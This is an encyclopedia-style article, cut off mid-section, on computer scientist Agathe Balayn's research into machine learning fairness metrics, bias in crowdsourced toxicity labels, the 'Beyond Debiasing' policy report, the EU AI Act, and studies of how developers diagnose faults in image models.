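# Agathe Balayn: research on machine learning fairness and how developers practise it

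## Education and early research on biased data, 2014 to 2021

Agathe Balayn is a computer scientist who studies the harms that machine learning (ML) systems cause and how their developers deal with those harms. An ML model is a program that learns its rules from example data instead of getting them from a programmer. In September 2026, Balayn joined the Research Center Trust (RC Trust) in Germany as a postdoctoral researcher in Jat Singh's Compliant and Accountable Systems group. According to the centre's announcement, the work there concerns how organisations produce, evaluate and govern AI systems (Wilking, 2026).

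According to Balayn's *Curriculum Vitae*, Balayn began a degree in systems and control at the French engineering school ENSTA ParisTech in September 2014 and a concurrent master's in computer science at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands in September 2016. Both ended in September 2018. In a first internship, in the summer of 2016, Balayn worked at the Research Institute for Cognition and Robotics in Bielefeld on a neural-network controller that lets a person guide an industrial robot arm by hand. In a second, from August to October 2017, Balayn built models at the Honda Research Institute in Japan that recognise and synthesise sign language from motion-capture recordings.

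Balayn's subject changed in November 2017, when Balayn became a graduate intern at IBM's Center for Advanced Studies in the Benelux and started the master's thesis there. Balayn stayed on as a researcher at IBM and TU Delft until March 2019, then began a doctorate in Delft's Web Information Systems group in April and completed it in 2023. The doctorate was supervised by Alessandro Bozzon, who had supervised the master's thesis, and Geert-Jan Houben, who had chaired the thesis committee.

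### Bias, fairness metrics and debiasing

Most research on algorithmic fairness starts from cases like this hypothetical one. A bank uses a model to sort loan applications from 100 men and 100 women, and the model approves 50 of the men and 30 of the women. The difference between the approval rates, here 20 percentage points, is a fairness metric, meaning a formula that compares a model's outputs or errors across groups. Researchers call equal approval rates statistical parity.

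Debiasing means changing the data, the model or its outputs to improve the chosen metric. The bank could correct old loan records before training, penalise the model for the gap during training, or lower the approval threshold for women afterwards until 50 of them pass.

In *Managing bias and unfairness in data for decision support*, Balayn, Lofi and Houben (2021) defined bias broadly, as a systematic difference in the labels that different classes of cases receive, and left it to people to judge whether a given difference is a problem. For example, a model should give higher risk scores to offenders who go on to reoffend, even though this counts as bias under their definition.

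Metrics can also conflict with each other. Suppose 50 of the men and 30 of the women would have repaid, and the bank approved exactly those people. The model made no mistakes, so it satisfies every metric that compares error rates across groups, but the approval gap is still 20 points. To close it, the bank would have to approve women who would default, turn away men who would repay, or both. Balayn and colleagues cited Chouldechova for the general result that no system can satisfy all the definitions at once.

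They also pointed out that different metrics suit different people. A client wants to know the chance of a wrongful rejection, the bank wants to know how many of the clients it rejected would have repaid, and a regulator may care mostly about who ends up with loans. These metrics are all group averages, so two women with identical finances may get opposite decisions while the overall rates look fine. Individual fairness metrics address this by requiring similar treatment for similar people.

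### Toxic sentences and the majority vote

In *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*, Balayn (2018) studied the task of predicting whether a sentence is toxic. In the dataset Balayn used, "toxic" roughly meant hateful, aggressive or disrespectful enough to make a reader leave the discussion. Unlike whether a client repays a loan in the bank example, whether a sentence is toxic is not a matter of fact.

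Labels for such data usually come from crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Several workers label each sentence, and the dataset's makers keep the majority answer, assuming this removes mistakes and cheating. This is reasonable when a question has one right answer, but two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence is toxic without either being mistaken.

Suppose 7 of 10 annotators call a sentence harmless and 3 call it toxic, and the dataset records only "harmless". A model that learns from this label will be wrong according to those three people, even if it scores perfectly against the dataset. If the same kind of reader is regularly in the minority, the filter will work less well for them.

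Balayn, Szlávik and Bozzon (2019), in *Unfairness towards subjective opinions in Machine Learning*, studied a dataset of 159,686 comments from Wikipedia discussions, each with ten ratings on a five-point scale from very toxic to very healthy. They found that annotators disagreed on 61% of the comments, even after the scale was reduced to toxic and non-toxic. Annotators split evenly on whether a comment claiming that Israeli policies killed Arab children was toxic. Another comment asked for figures linking the ozone hole to cancer, and a fifth of its annotators rated it toxic.

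In *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations*, Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues (2018) looked at the same data worker by worker. After they removed 50 likely spammers, only 0.09% of the workers, about four of the roughly 4,300 in the dataset, agreed with the majority every time. Workers rated hundreds of comments each on average, and almost anyone will disagree with the majority at least once in that many, which makes the figure a little less striking. Still, it shows that almost no one matches the "majority reader" for whom such a model works.

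To fix this, they stopped merging the votes and gave the model each worker's own rating of a sentence, along with the sentence and the worker's age, gender and education. They chose them because psychologists had found that these traits influence how people judge offensive speech. The model could now make different predictions about the same sentence for different readers.

Adding the workers' details made almost no difference on average. A simple classifier trained on majority labels matched individual ratings 70% of the time, as did the version with the details. The benefit appeared only when the researchers sorted workers by how often they disagreed with the majority, and only with some versions of the data. Accuracy rose for the frequent dissenters when the researchers rebalanced the dataset to give clear and ambiguous sentences equal weight, but adding the workers' details did not help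 when they rebalanced it by demographic group.

An average hides exactly the people at issue here, so Balayn and colleagues proposed a metric that does not. It works as follows:

1. Compute how often each worker disagrees with the majority, and group the workers by that rate.
2. Measure the model's accuracy for each worker, then take the mean within each group.
3. Take the standard deviation of the group means as the unfairness score, and their average as the general performance.

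For instance, if three groups had accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, performance would be 0.7 and unfairness about 0.08. In the experiment, the model trained on majority labels scored 0.07 for unfairness, and the model that used information about the readers scored 0.04. Both had a general performance of 0.68.

This improvement depends on how the workers are grouped. When Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, grouped them by age, gender and education instead, the model given information about its readers was the more biased of the two. Some of this may be noise. The data included 1,862 workers between 18 and 30 but only 30 over 60, and the two researchers warned that results for the rarest groups were not statistically sound. They recommended that dataset makers decide beforehand which traits of readers matter, recruit enough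 workers of each kind, and publish the dataset's make-up, though they acknowledged that this would be slow and expensive. The metric was added to AI Fairness 360, IBM's software package of fairness metrics and debiasing methods for developers.

The approach assumes, as Balayn stated in the thesis, that a fair model is one that can return each user's own opinion. This makes sense for a personal filter, since a child and an adult may want different comments hidden. It is much less useful to a moderator, who must either delete a comment for everyone or leave it up, and so still has to decide whose opinion counts. The system also reduces readers' privacy because it requires personal details about them, as Balayn and colleagues acknowledged. They also worried that ignoring minority opinions contributes to filter bubbles. A filter tuned to each reader's tolerance could plausibly do the same, but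 they tested neither effect.

Later research supports the underlying observation that it matters who does the labelling. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) examined annotators' judgements of whether two comments had been treated fairly relative to each other. These judgements differed significantly with the annotators' demographic identities, and models trained on different groups' judgements behaved significantly differently.

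### What the detectors were detecting

Two literature surveys from 2021 went beyond this one dataset. The first, *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*, grew out of the toxicity work. In it, Balayn, Jie Yang, Zoltán Szlávik and Bozzon compared what psychologists knew about hostile language with how computer scientists built detectors for it.

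They began with about twenty terms from earlier surveys, such as hate speech, cyberbullying and flaming, and searched five databases for computer science papers that combined one of these terms with words like "detection" or "dataset". They removed duplicates and papers on spam or trolling, checked the references of the rest, and ended with 219 papers. They did most of the search at the end of 2018, with additions from 2019 and 2020. They searched the psychology literature less systematically, looking in social psychology journals for definitions and for factors that affect perception, and cited a selection of what they found.

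The first problem was terminology. Balayn and colleagues drew up common definitions from seven properties of hostile language, including the author's intention, the target and the effect on the reader, and then checked what each paper had studied. They found ambiguity in 58% of the papers. Nineteen papers that claimed to be about cyberbullying were about aggression in general, without the repetition over time that makes it bullying. Ten used "abusive" for what the survey classed as aggression. The 58% figure calls for some caution because it depends on the survey's own definitions, and where the computer science literature was evenly split, Balayn and colleagues chose the definition nearest to their own intuition. The ambiguity still matters in practice, because a company that buys a "cyberbullying detector" may get one that detects aggression in general.

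The second gap was that the computer science work largely ignored context. Psychologists had found that women rate tweets as aggressive more often than men do, that people who often face racial prejudice perceive hate speech more strongly, and that an insult to one person seems more offensive than an insult to a group. It also matters who is speaking and whether the remark is public. Some standard methods made the problem worse. Researchers often collected examples by searching for keywords, which misses coded insults and teaches a model that hostile language contains those words. Many also treated disagreement between annotators as a sign of poor quality, a habit Balayn had criticised in the master's thesis.

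Detectors of the time performed worse on datasets other than their own. The survey cited a model that scored 70 on its own test data and 21.1 on another dataset, on a 100-point measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Such a drop can have several causes, and the survey did not determine how much of it came from muddled definitions or missing context.

### Treating unfairness before there is a model

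Balayn wrote the second survey with Houben and Christoph Lofi, also of the Web Information Systems group. It appeared in *The VLDB Journal*, a database research journal, and reviewed what specialists in data management, who design methods to store, clean, combine and query data, had contributed to fairness.

Balayn and colleagues found very little data management research on bias and fairness. Between August 2019 and December 2020, they searched the full history of the field's main journals and conferences for words such as "bias", "fair", "discrimination" and "diversity". After they excluded papers about sharing computing resources fairly between machines, 34 papers remained, 17 of them full-length, compared with a few hundred or more in fields such as machine learning and human-computer interaction. They found hardly anything on how cleaning or merging data affects the fairness of the eventual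 model, and no significant work on database design, the stage at which someone decides what information to record about people.

Routine data cleaning can cause harm even if no one changes the learning algorithm. Balayn (2023), in *On developers' practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems*, later gave the example of a developer who builds a system to allocate welfare benefits and deletes every record with a missing value. If one population has more incomplete records than others, more of its records are removed from the training data. The model then makes more errors about its members, and they may lose benefits.

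The survey proposed that developers write down what fairness requires in their case before building anything. They would then translate these requirements into statistical constraints on the data, which the database system would check just as it already checks that a date field contains a date. The checks would continue after launch, on new data and on the system's outputs. In the bank example, a constraint might limit the difference between men's and women's approval rates in the historical records to 5 percentage points. The database would then flag the 20-point gap before anyone trained a model on those records.

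Balayn and colleagues had practical reasons for this order of work. Developers often discovered unfairness only after launch, when it had already harmed people and was expensive to fix. Interviews by other researchers had also shown that some practitioners have more say over data collection than over the algorithm, while most published debiasing methods changed the algorithm. Some of the necessary tools also existed already. Asudeh and colleagues had developed a way to find combinations of attributes that too few records cover, such as older women with part-time jobs, and to work out which additional records were most worth collecting. Salimi and colleagues had treated an unfair dataset as a database in need of repair, and inserted records until the protected attribute and the outcome no longer depended on each other, except through factors that a practitioner had declared acceptable.

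In 2021 the proposal was a research agenda, and no one had shown that a complete system of this kind works. Balayn and her co-authors conceded that a model can pick up new biases from the algorithm even when its training data pass every check. The constraints also depend on knowing each person's gender, ethnicity or other protected attribute, which organisations often do not record. The hardest step is the first one, choosing the metric and the threshold. According to the survey, a system can be fair by its metric and still seem unfair to the people it affects. Balayn pursued this problem the same year in a policy report with Seda Gürses for the organisation European Digital Rights (EDRi).

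## The 2021 report with Seda Gürses against relying on debiasing

Balayn met Seda Gürses, an associate professor at TU Delft's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, at the end of the first year of the doctorate. In 2021 they wrote a workshop paper with Bogdan Kulynych about the image datasets that developers use to train computer vision models. Other researchers had exposed harmful material in well-known image datasets, but they had mostly examined finished datasets or single steps in making them. The three proposed following the images through the whole process of creation, change and use, and outlined a preliminary model of its usual steps.

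*Beyond Debiasing* is a 155-page policy report by Balayn and Gürses. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, commissioned and reviewed it, but the foreword includes a notice that it is not an EDRi position. EDRi published it on 21 September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Balayn and Gürses argued that policymakers misunderstood debiasing, and that even if they understood it, debiasing would not end discrimination by AI systems. They also thought that the focus on data and algorithms distracted from how companies produce AI and who comes to depend on those companies.

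### What policymakers expected of debiasing

Balayn and Gürses compared six policy documents, including the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, the EU's anti-racism action plan and the proposal for the AI Act. They described all six as EU documents, although one came from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation.

All six documents named discrimination as a risk, often without defining it, and all called for less biased datasets. None explained in any depth how a developer should decide what the data should look like, or how an authority could check. The white paper's example was a system that works less well for women because its developers trained it mainly on data from men. More data about women might well fix that system. Balayn and Gürses objected that the documents treated this kind of repair as a general answer to discrimination and assumed an unbiased dataset could exist. People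 disagree about which outputs are desirable, as Balayn had already found with toxic comments.

Balayn and Gürses overstated their criticism in the executive summary, where they wrote that the documents fail to consider bias in models and their outputs. Their own comparison lists a "biased algorithm" among the causes named in the white paper, and biased outputs among those in the AI Act proposal. In the body of the report, they wrote more fairly that every document concentrated on data and a few went beyond it.

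### What debiasing changes and what it leaves alone

One of the report's worked examples shows how developers can debias a model's outputs. A model scores 300 women and 500 men, and a bank approves everyone above 0.5, which is 150 women (50%) and 300 men (60%). The bank then rejects 50 of the approved men whose scores were close to the threshold. Both approval rates are now 50%, which satisfies the metric perfectly, but no additional women get loans. Balayn and Gürses used the example to explain the method, not to criticise it, but it also illustrates how a metric can improve without helping the people it was supposed to protect.

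Balayn and Gürses distinguished a system's outputs from its outcomes, meaning the effects of those outputs on people. Fairness metrics measure only the outputs. A judge might follow a risk score for one defendant and ignore the same score for another, and comparing the scores would not reveal the difference in treatment.

The simplest method, deleting the protected attribute from the data, often fails. Where housing is segregated, a model can use the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. Deleting the attribute also makes it harder to check the model for bias later.

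Debiasing research is also limited in scope, since most of it concerns decisions about individuals in a few areas, such as lending, hiring and criminal justice, or the classification of texts and images. Balayn and Gürses gave the example of the game *Pokémon Go*, which placed fewer of its creatures in rural areas and in poor neighbourhoods with racial minorities. This inequality involved no decision about an individual that a developer could have corrected.

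A company can also debias the wrong part of the system. Suppose a social network ranks posts by engagement, which pushes minority voices down and hate speech up. The company can add a filter for extremist posts and make sure it removes the same proportion of posts from each group of users. The filter then passes its fairness test, but the ranking that caused the problem hasn't changed.

Some failures are also hard to foresee or repair. Google's image recognition service more often mistook a thermometer for a gun when the hand holding it had darker skin. Finding this in advance would have required pictures of many objects in hands of many skin colours. According to Balayn and Gürses, Google could only make the service apply the label "gun" less readily. When the service confused Black people with gorillas, Google removed the label "gorilla".

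### When fairness metrics conflict

Even where suitable metrics exist, they may be impossible to satisfy together. In the hypothetical bank from the previous section, 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women would repay, and with perfect predictions the bank would approve exactly those people. If it had to approve 40 people in each group, then even with perfect predictions it would have to turn away ten men who would repay and lend to ten women who would default.

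| | Perfect predictor: men | Perfect predictor: women | Equal approval: men | Equal approval: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Rejected, among those who would repay | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Approved, among those who would default | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Repaid, among those approved | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

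Equal approval gives the two groups the same approval rate and the same overall error rate, but the other three comparisons are now unequal. The errors also harm different people, and no formula can determine which harm is worse. The bank denies loans to ten men who would have repaid them, while ten women take on debts they cannot pay and the bank loses money on those loans.

Real models make mistakes, so fairness metrics can conflict even if no one demands equal approval rates. Suppose the bank approves 50 men, of whom 40 repay, and 30 women, of whom 24 repay. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay. The bank also rejects 20% of the applicants in each group who would have repaid, ten of 50 men and six of 30 women. But it approves 20% of the men who would default, ten of 50, and only about 9% of the women who would, six of 70.

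The general relation behind this example is the one Chouldechova used:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that would repay, and PPV is the share of approved applicants who do. FNR is the share of would-be repayers whom the bank rejects, and FPR is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but a different p, their FPRs must differ, unless every approved applicant repays. A better algorithm can make these errors rarer, but the conflict remains as long as it makes any and the repayment rates differ.

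A well-known dispute about COMPAS, software that some US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, had this form. ProPublica journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that the total percentage of errors was similar for both groups. Both statements can be true, just as the equal-approval policy in the table has a 10% error rate for men and for women but makes opposite kinds of error for each.

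Balayn and Gürses stated the result too broadly when they wrote that one model cannot fulfil multiple debiasing requirements. Some metrics are compatible, and this particular conflict disappears if the groups repay at the same rate. An organisation can also accept small gaps on several metrics instead of closing one gap completely. In most realistic cases, though, someone still has to choose which gaps to tolerate, and that choice favours some people over others.

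### Who chooses, and what the choice leaves out

Balayn and Gürses's main political objection was that relying on debiasing lets the companies that provide AI systems, rather than lawmakers, decide what counts as discrimination, when it has occurred and when they have done enough about it. These companies may have little incentive to choose well. For example, a bank that can pick its own fairness metric has an obvious reason to pick one that its most profitable policy already satisfies.

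In the last part of their argument, Balayn and Gürses proposed four wider ways of looking at AI, the first of which concerns machine learning itself. A model repeats patterns in past data, which can be harmful if those patterns come from discrimination. Predictive policing software, for example, sends officers to places where the police recorded crime before. The officers then record more crime there, and the software uses the new records to send them back. Some tasks are also unsound from the start. A system meant to infer criminal character from faces could have equal error rates for every group and still be pseudoscience.

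The second way is to look at production, including working conditions, environmental damage, and what happens to a model after its first training. If one company checks its training data for bias and another later adapts the model to a different task, the check may miss the bias that matters.

The other two concern infrastructure and organisations. Machine learning needs a lot of computing power, which a few large technology companies control, so Balayn and Gürses expected its spread to give those companies more technical, financial and political power. They also expected schools, hospitals and other public institutions to come to depend on them for everyday work, and possibly to become less able to serve the public.

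They made six recommendations:

1. Policymakers who want technical solutions should define the problem, set criteria for success and explain the known limits.
2. The law should limit providers' discretion over discrimination, move attention from debiasing to independent bias audits, and set hard limits on the use of sensitive data.
3. Regulation should cover more kinds of AI and more kinds of harm, including labour conditions and environmental damage, and should ban systems that reproduce racist or biologically essentialist ideas.
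4. People and communities should be able to contest AI systems, trigger audits and demand redress.
5. AI policy should address large technology companies' control of computing infrastructure.
6. Organisations that adopt AI should get protection and rights of redress against their suppliers, and should also be accountable themselves.

Balayn and Gürses deliberately left out two other popular responses, making models explainable and designing them together with users. In their view, both focus on the technology and its providers, and rarely lead anyone to ask whether a system should exist.

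### How far the technical results support the politics

The conflict between metrics would arise even at a bank that runs a simple model on its own computer and buys nothing from a large technology company. This conflict therefore supports the claim that someone has to make a value judgement, but it is not evidence that AI concentrates power in a few firms. Testing that separate prediction about the economy would require information such as market shares, contract terms and how much it costs a hospital to change supplier.

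The report's claim that debiasing gives power to providers "by design" is also too strong. A legislature could set the metric and the threshold itself, or leave them to a regulator, and providers would then have to apply them. The criticism fits the policy documents of the time, which left these choices open, better than it fits debiasing itself.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful test case for debiasing. According to Deman's student law paper *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the tax authorities introduced a self-learning system in 2013 to find errors and fraud in applications, and it used nationality as a risk factor. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and made them repay large sums. Comparing error rates by nationality could have exposed the disparity early. But equalizing those rates would only have spread the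 false accusations more evenly, and the families would still not have understood the decisions against them.

Balayn and Gürses still accepted debiasing for the narrow applications that suit it. *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, EDRi's own summary, repeats this point. They also favoured audits, which measure bias without necessarily correcting it. The record of outside audits is a good argument for measurement. ProPublica's findings on COMPAS came from comparing errors across groups, as did Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial systems for classifying gender from faces made more mistakes on women and on people with darker skin. After public audits of this kind, several companies made their datasets more representative.

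An independent auditor still has to choose a metric, so audits face the same conflict described above. Audits also often need data on ethnicity, health or other sensitive traits, which Balayn and Gürses wanted to restrict. Balayn and Gürses recognised this tension, but strict limits on such data will sometimes leave discrimination unmeasured.

Shrishak came to a similar view in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, but put more emphasis on the usefulness of the methods, calling technical approaches necessary but not sufficient. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published this expert report in 2025, though it does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. More data about women can help if a medical dataset contains too few women with heart attacks, but more data will not help if a system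 that screens job applications relies on details that stand in for gender. Shrishak also warned that many fairness metrics come from the United States, some of them from a rule of thumb in federal employment regulation, and are not valid elsewhere.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, examined the legal side for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. She concluded that fairness methods can neither demonstrate nor prevent discrimination well enough, the university's magazine Cursor reported in April 2026 in *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. If a hiring algorithm selects more men than women, a metric can measure the difference, but it cannot determine whether there is a good reason for it or which population is the right comparison. Weerts also criticised methods that only add a constraint such as equal selection, because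 a model can meet the constraint in countless ways unrelated to its purpose.

This agrees with much of what Balayn and Gürses had written about metrics five years earlier. Weerts was more hopeful than the strictest critics about governments using algorithms to detect fraud, and thought a careful version should be possible in some cases. But Weerts doubted it would be worthwhile, since such a system needs many experts to build and maintain.

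### Reception and the AI Act

Computer Weekly covered *Beyond Debiasing* in a September 2021 article, *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone*. The article presented the report's argument at length, alongside a United Nations call for a moratorium on high-risk AI, and quoted no one who disagreed. Gürses and Balayn published an opinion piece, *Regulate artificial intelligence more intelligently*, with the news service Table.Media on 21 December 2022, before the EU had agreed on the final text of the AI Act. They returned to opinion writing together in 2024.

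The AI Act became law in 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. Some of its content resembles what Balayn and Gürses asked for. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and the use of biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must generally agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and access it needs to comply. The resemblance is not evidence that the report influenced the Act, especially since EDRi and other groups had called for bans before the report appeared.

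On bias, the Act mostly follows the approach Balayn and Gürses had criticised. Providers of high-risk systems must look for harmful biases in their data and take measures to prevent and correct them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring for loans as high-risk, so the bank in the example would have to do this. But the Act does not specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap, so the bank would still have to choose whether to equalise approvals or errors.

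Technical standards could fill in some of this detail, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

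The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. These organisations may already process sensitive data to look for bias, but the duty to look for it does not yet apply to high-risk systems, and the amendment creates no such duty for the newly included organisations.

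To use this permission, an organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access and reuse, and delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised allowing such processing only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes that requirement.

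These safeguards partly meet Balayn and Gürses's call for hard limits, but one could hinder the independent audits they also call for. It bars the organisation from transferring the sensitive data to other parties or letting them access it. Read literally, an outside auditor could not use this permission to obtain the data and would have to rely on the organisation's own calculations.

Deman concluded that the Act is best understood as a product-safety law that regulates bias, and is poorly suited to preventing discrimination in the legal sense. Deman also saw a gap in the Act where bias emerges only once a system is in use. Existing EU non-discrimination law still determines whether discrimination has occurred. If a rejected applicant sued the bank, a court would have to decide whether the difference in treatment had an objective and reasonable justification, even if the bank had met every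 technical requirement in the Act.

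## Studies of developers and the doctoral thesis, 2021 to 2023

During the doctorate, Balayn moved from studying datasets to studying the people who build models with them. Researchers had by then proposed more than 30 fairness metrics and many debiasing methods, and companies and public bodies had written ethics guidelines, yet ML systems kept causing harm. In the thesis, Balayn argued that a main reason was that researchers knew little about what developers do at work. For example, developers can't use a debiasing method if they have never heard of it or can't get the data it requires.

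The evidence that harms were not decreasing was weak, and Balayn acknowledged that no one had precise yearly figures. The AI Incident Database, a public record, listed more than 2,400 harms at the time, but such a list also grows when more people use AI or report problems. Whether or not harms were decreasing, if many of them begin with developers' choices, it helps to know how developers make those choices.

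Balayn followed design research in identifying needs before developing tools. Norman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, had criticised the habit of inventing a technology first and looking for a need afterwards. In the thesis, Balayn uses the 2021 surveys and part of the EDRi report to describe what researchers had proposed, compares this with interviews about what developers do, and then develops tools for one of the problems this comparison revealed.

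### From a developer's choice to a harm

Balayn separated five steps in the welfare example from the first section. The developer's practice of deleting incomplete records causes a bug, which is that a population is missing from the training data. The failure is that the model makes more errors about members of that population. The hazard is that no one oversees the decisions, so these errors could lead to unfair treatment, and the harm is lost benefits.

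The distinctions help show where someone could intervene. The developer could keep the incomplete records, or a caseworker could review the decisions before anyone loses money. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the problem, because if the developer cleans the test data in the same way, people with incomplete records are missing from the test too and the model can still score well.

Balayn also asked developers about hazards that do not come from a model's outputs, such as a harmful purpose or environmental damage, but built tools only for failures in outputs.

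### How developers look for faults in image models

For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about faults in computer vision models. All had worked in companies or public organisations for at least three years. Four had built computer vision models only a few times, seven had less than four years' experience building them, and seven had more.

Each interview lasted about an hour and used the same hypothetical task. A company wants to help blind people understand the rooms they are in. An intern has trained a model on pictures from the web to recognise bathrooms, bedrooms, dining rooms, kitchens and living rooms, and has now left. Participants had to decide whether the company could deploy the model and, if not, what to fix. They saw the model's accuracy on test images, a table of which rooms it confused with which, and some sample pictures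 with its predictions. They then described aloud what they would do.

The researchers had planted several problems. The training pictures were professional photographs of fancy rooms, but users would take ordinary photographs at home. Some objects appeared in only one type of room. If every living room in the training data has a television and no other room does, a model can learn to recognise televisions instead of living rooms, and may then mistake a bedroom with a television for a living room.

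Most participants started with the model's visible mistakes. Only two, both highly experienced, worried about whether it would still work on photographs that were darker than the training pictures or otherwise different from them. Six considered that it might be confident but wrong. About three-quarters of those with medium or high experience discussed searching for hidden problems only after the interviewer prompted them. A test set of web pictures would miss such problems, because a model can do well on those pictures and still fail in someone's home.

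The participants also disagreed about when the model would be good enough. One wanted accuracy above 95% because blind people's safety was at stake, another wanted as much accuracy as possible, and a third would have asked the business. Of the 18 participants, 17 discussed whether the model relied on sensible features, such as an oven to recognise a kitchen. Some thought this hardly mattered if the predictions were right, and one no longer checked the features once a model reached 99.9% accuracy.

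When participants suspected what was causing a problem, they usually changed the data or the model, retrained it and looked for an improvement. Only three described testing the suspicion first, for example by masking part of a picture to see whether the prediction changed. Balayn and colleagues thought such a test would probably be more efficient than retraining the model for every guess, but participants found it difficult.

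Almost no one mentioned the debugging tools that researchers had published, and Balayn and colleagues attributed this to a lack of awareness. The main exception was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a model's prediction. No participant had learned a debugging procedure as part of a degree, and most had picked one up from colleagues, blog posts and experience. The researchers recommended better teaching and a shared library of methods and examples. They did not want a single standard procedure, because the right one depends on the application.

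These interviews recorded what people said they would do with a hypothetical model that someone else had built. The participants had no code to run and no competing demands from an employer. A developer who forgot about lighting in a one-hour interview might notice it after a week with the real photographs. But the researchers told participants where the training pictures came from and who would take the new ones, and even with that hint, few saw the problem.

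### Tools for seeing what a model relies on

The technical half of the thesis deals with models that predict the right label from the wrong features. Balayn proposed that developers examine a model's accuracy and also its "mechanisms", the rules by which it connects features of an image to a label. To examine the mechanisms, developers need to know which features the model uses and which it should use.

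Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, developed a method called SECA (short for "semantic concept extraction and analysis") to find the features a model uses. Their example was a model that distinguishes ambulances from vans. A saliency map can show that the model looked at a patch on the side of one ambulance, but a developer would have to examine many such maps to work out that the patch is usually a red cross. SECA has crowd workers do this part:

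1. The software computes saliency maps for a set of images.
2. Crowd workers name what they see in the highlighted areas, such as "cross sign" or "orange stripe".
3. The software turns their answers into a table, which records whether each feature is present or absent in each image.
4. Standard statistical methods find the features, or combinations of features, that go with each of the model's predictions.

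Suppose the table contains 50 images in which workers named both a cross sign and a flashing light, and the model labelled 48 of them "ambulance". This suggests that the model uses the combination. If "blue sky" is just as strongly associated with "ambulance", the model may have learned something about where photographers take pictures of ambulances. Developers can look for patterns like these without a theory in mind, or check a specific suspicion with a query such as "orange stripe and light, but no chassis".

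Earlier methods made it harder to ask such questions. TCAV needed 50 to 150 example images for each concept a developer wanted to test. ACE grouped similar image patches automatically, but people had to work out what each group had in common. Balayn and colleagues used crowd workers because the image-recognition software of the time was too crude. In one of their examples, it labelled an entire ambulance "bus", which gives a developer no information about the cross or the light.

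Explanations of a neural network are hard to check because no one knows for certain what it has learned. Balayn and colleagues therefore built biases into models and tested whether SECA could find them. They reported that its explanations were more varied, informative and relevant than those of existing methods, at a reasonable cost. The method still depends on the saliency maps from its first step. If these highlight irrelevant pixels, crowd workers will name things the model never used. The table also records only whether a feature is present, not how strongly it influenced the prediction.

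Balayn, Gaole He, Andrea Hu, Jie Yang and Ujwal Gadiraju designed a game to find out from crowd workers which features a model should use. It was a "game with a purpose", meaning that people produce useful data by playing it. The game was meant to collect tacit knowledge, things that people know but seldom write down, such as that a kitchen usually has an oven but a television could be in almost any room. A developer could then compare this knowledge with SECA's results. If a model recognises kitchens by their tables and no player would, the model probably has a problem. A demonstration of the game won the best demo award at the human computation conference HCOMP in 2021, and the full paper was nominated for best paper at the Web Conference in 2022.

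To study whether developers could use such information, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built the interface described in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*. They first interviewed practitioners about their needs and showed them successive mock-ups. The interface combined performance figures, training images and saliency maps with SECA-style written descriptions. Users could search the explanations, compare them between classes, and check what the model predicted for images with or without a given feature.

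The researchers then tested it with 18 practitioners. They illustrated its use with a model that identifies bird species and recognises the Gila woodpecker partly by the cactus it sits on. A saliency map would highlight the cactus in a single image. The descriptions in words could show whether the model relied on cacti throughout the dataset, and how often it was right when it did.

Two-thirds of the 18 participants identified bugs, though the sample is too small to predict how often developers in general would succeed. Participants combined pictures and words and worked through the functions in many different orders, which supported the decision not to impose a fixed procedure. But some found the explanations overwhelming, and others misread them. Balayn and colleagues attributed some wrong diagnoses to confirmation bias. A developer who already suspects the cactus may see it highlighted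 in a few images, grow more confident and stop looking, even if the real fault is elsewhere.

### Do fairness toolkits make developers think?

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) investigated whether fairness toolkits help developers think about harms or merely give them something to tick off. One such toolkit is IBM's AI Fairness 360, which includes Balayn's metric for toxicity models. The researchers interviewed 30 practitioners, recruited between April and June 2022, who worked in fields such as healthcare and finance. Eleven had used Fairlearn, which researchers at Microsoft presented in 2020, and nine had used AI Fairness 360. The other ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness.

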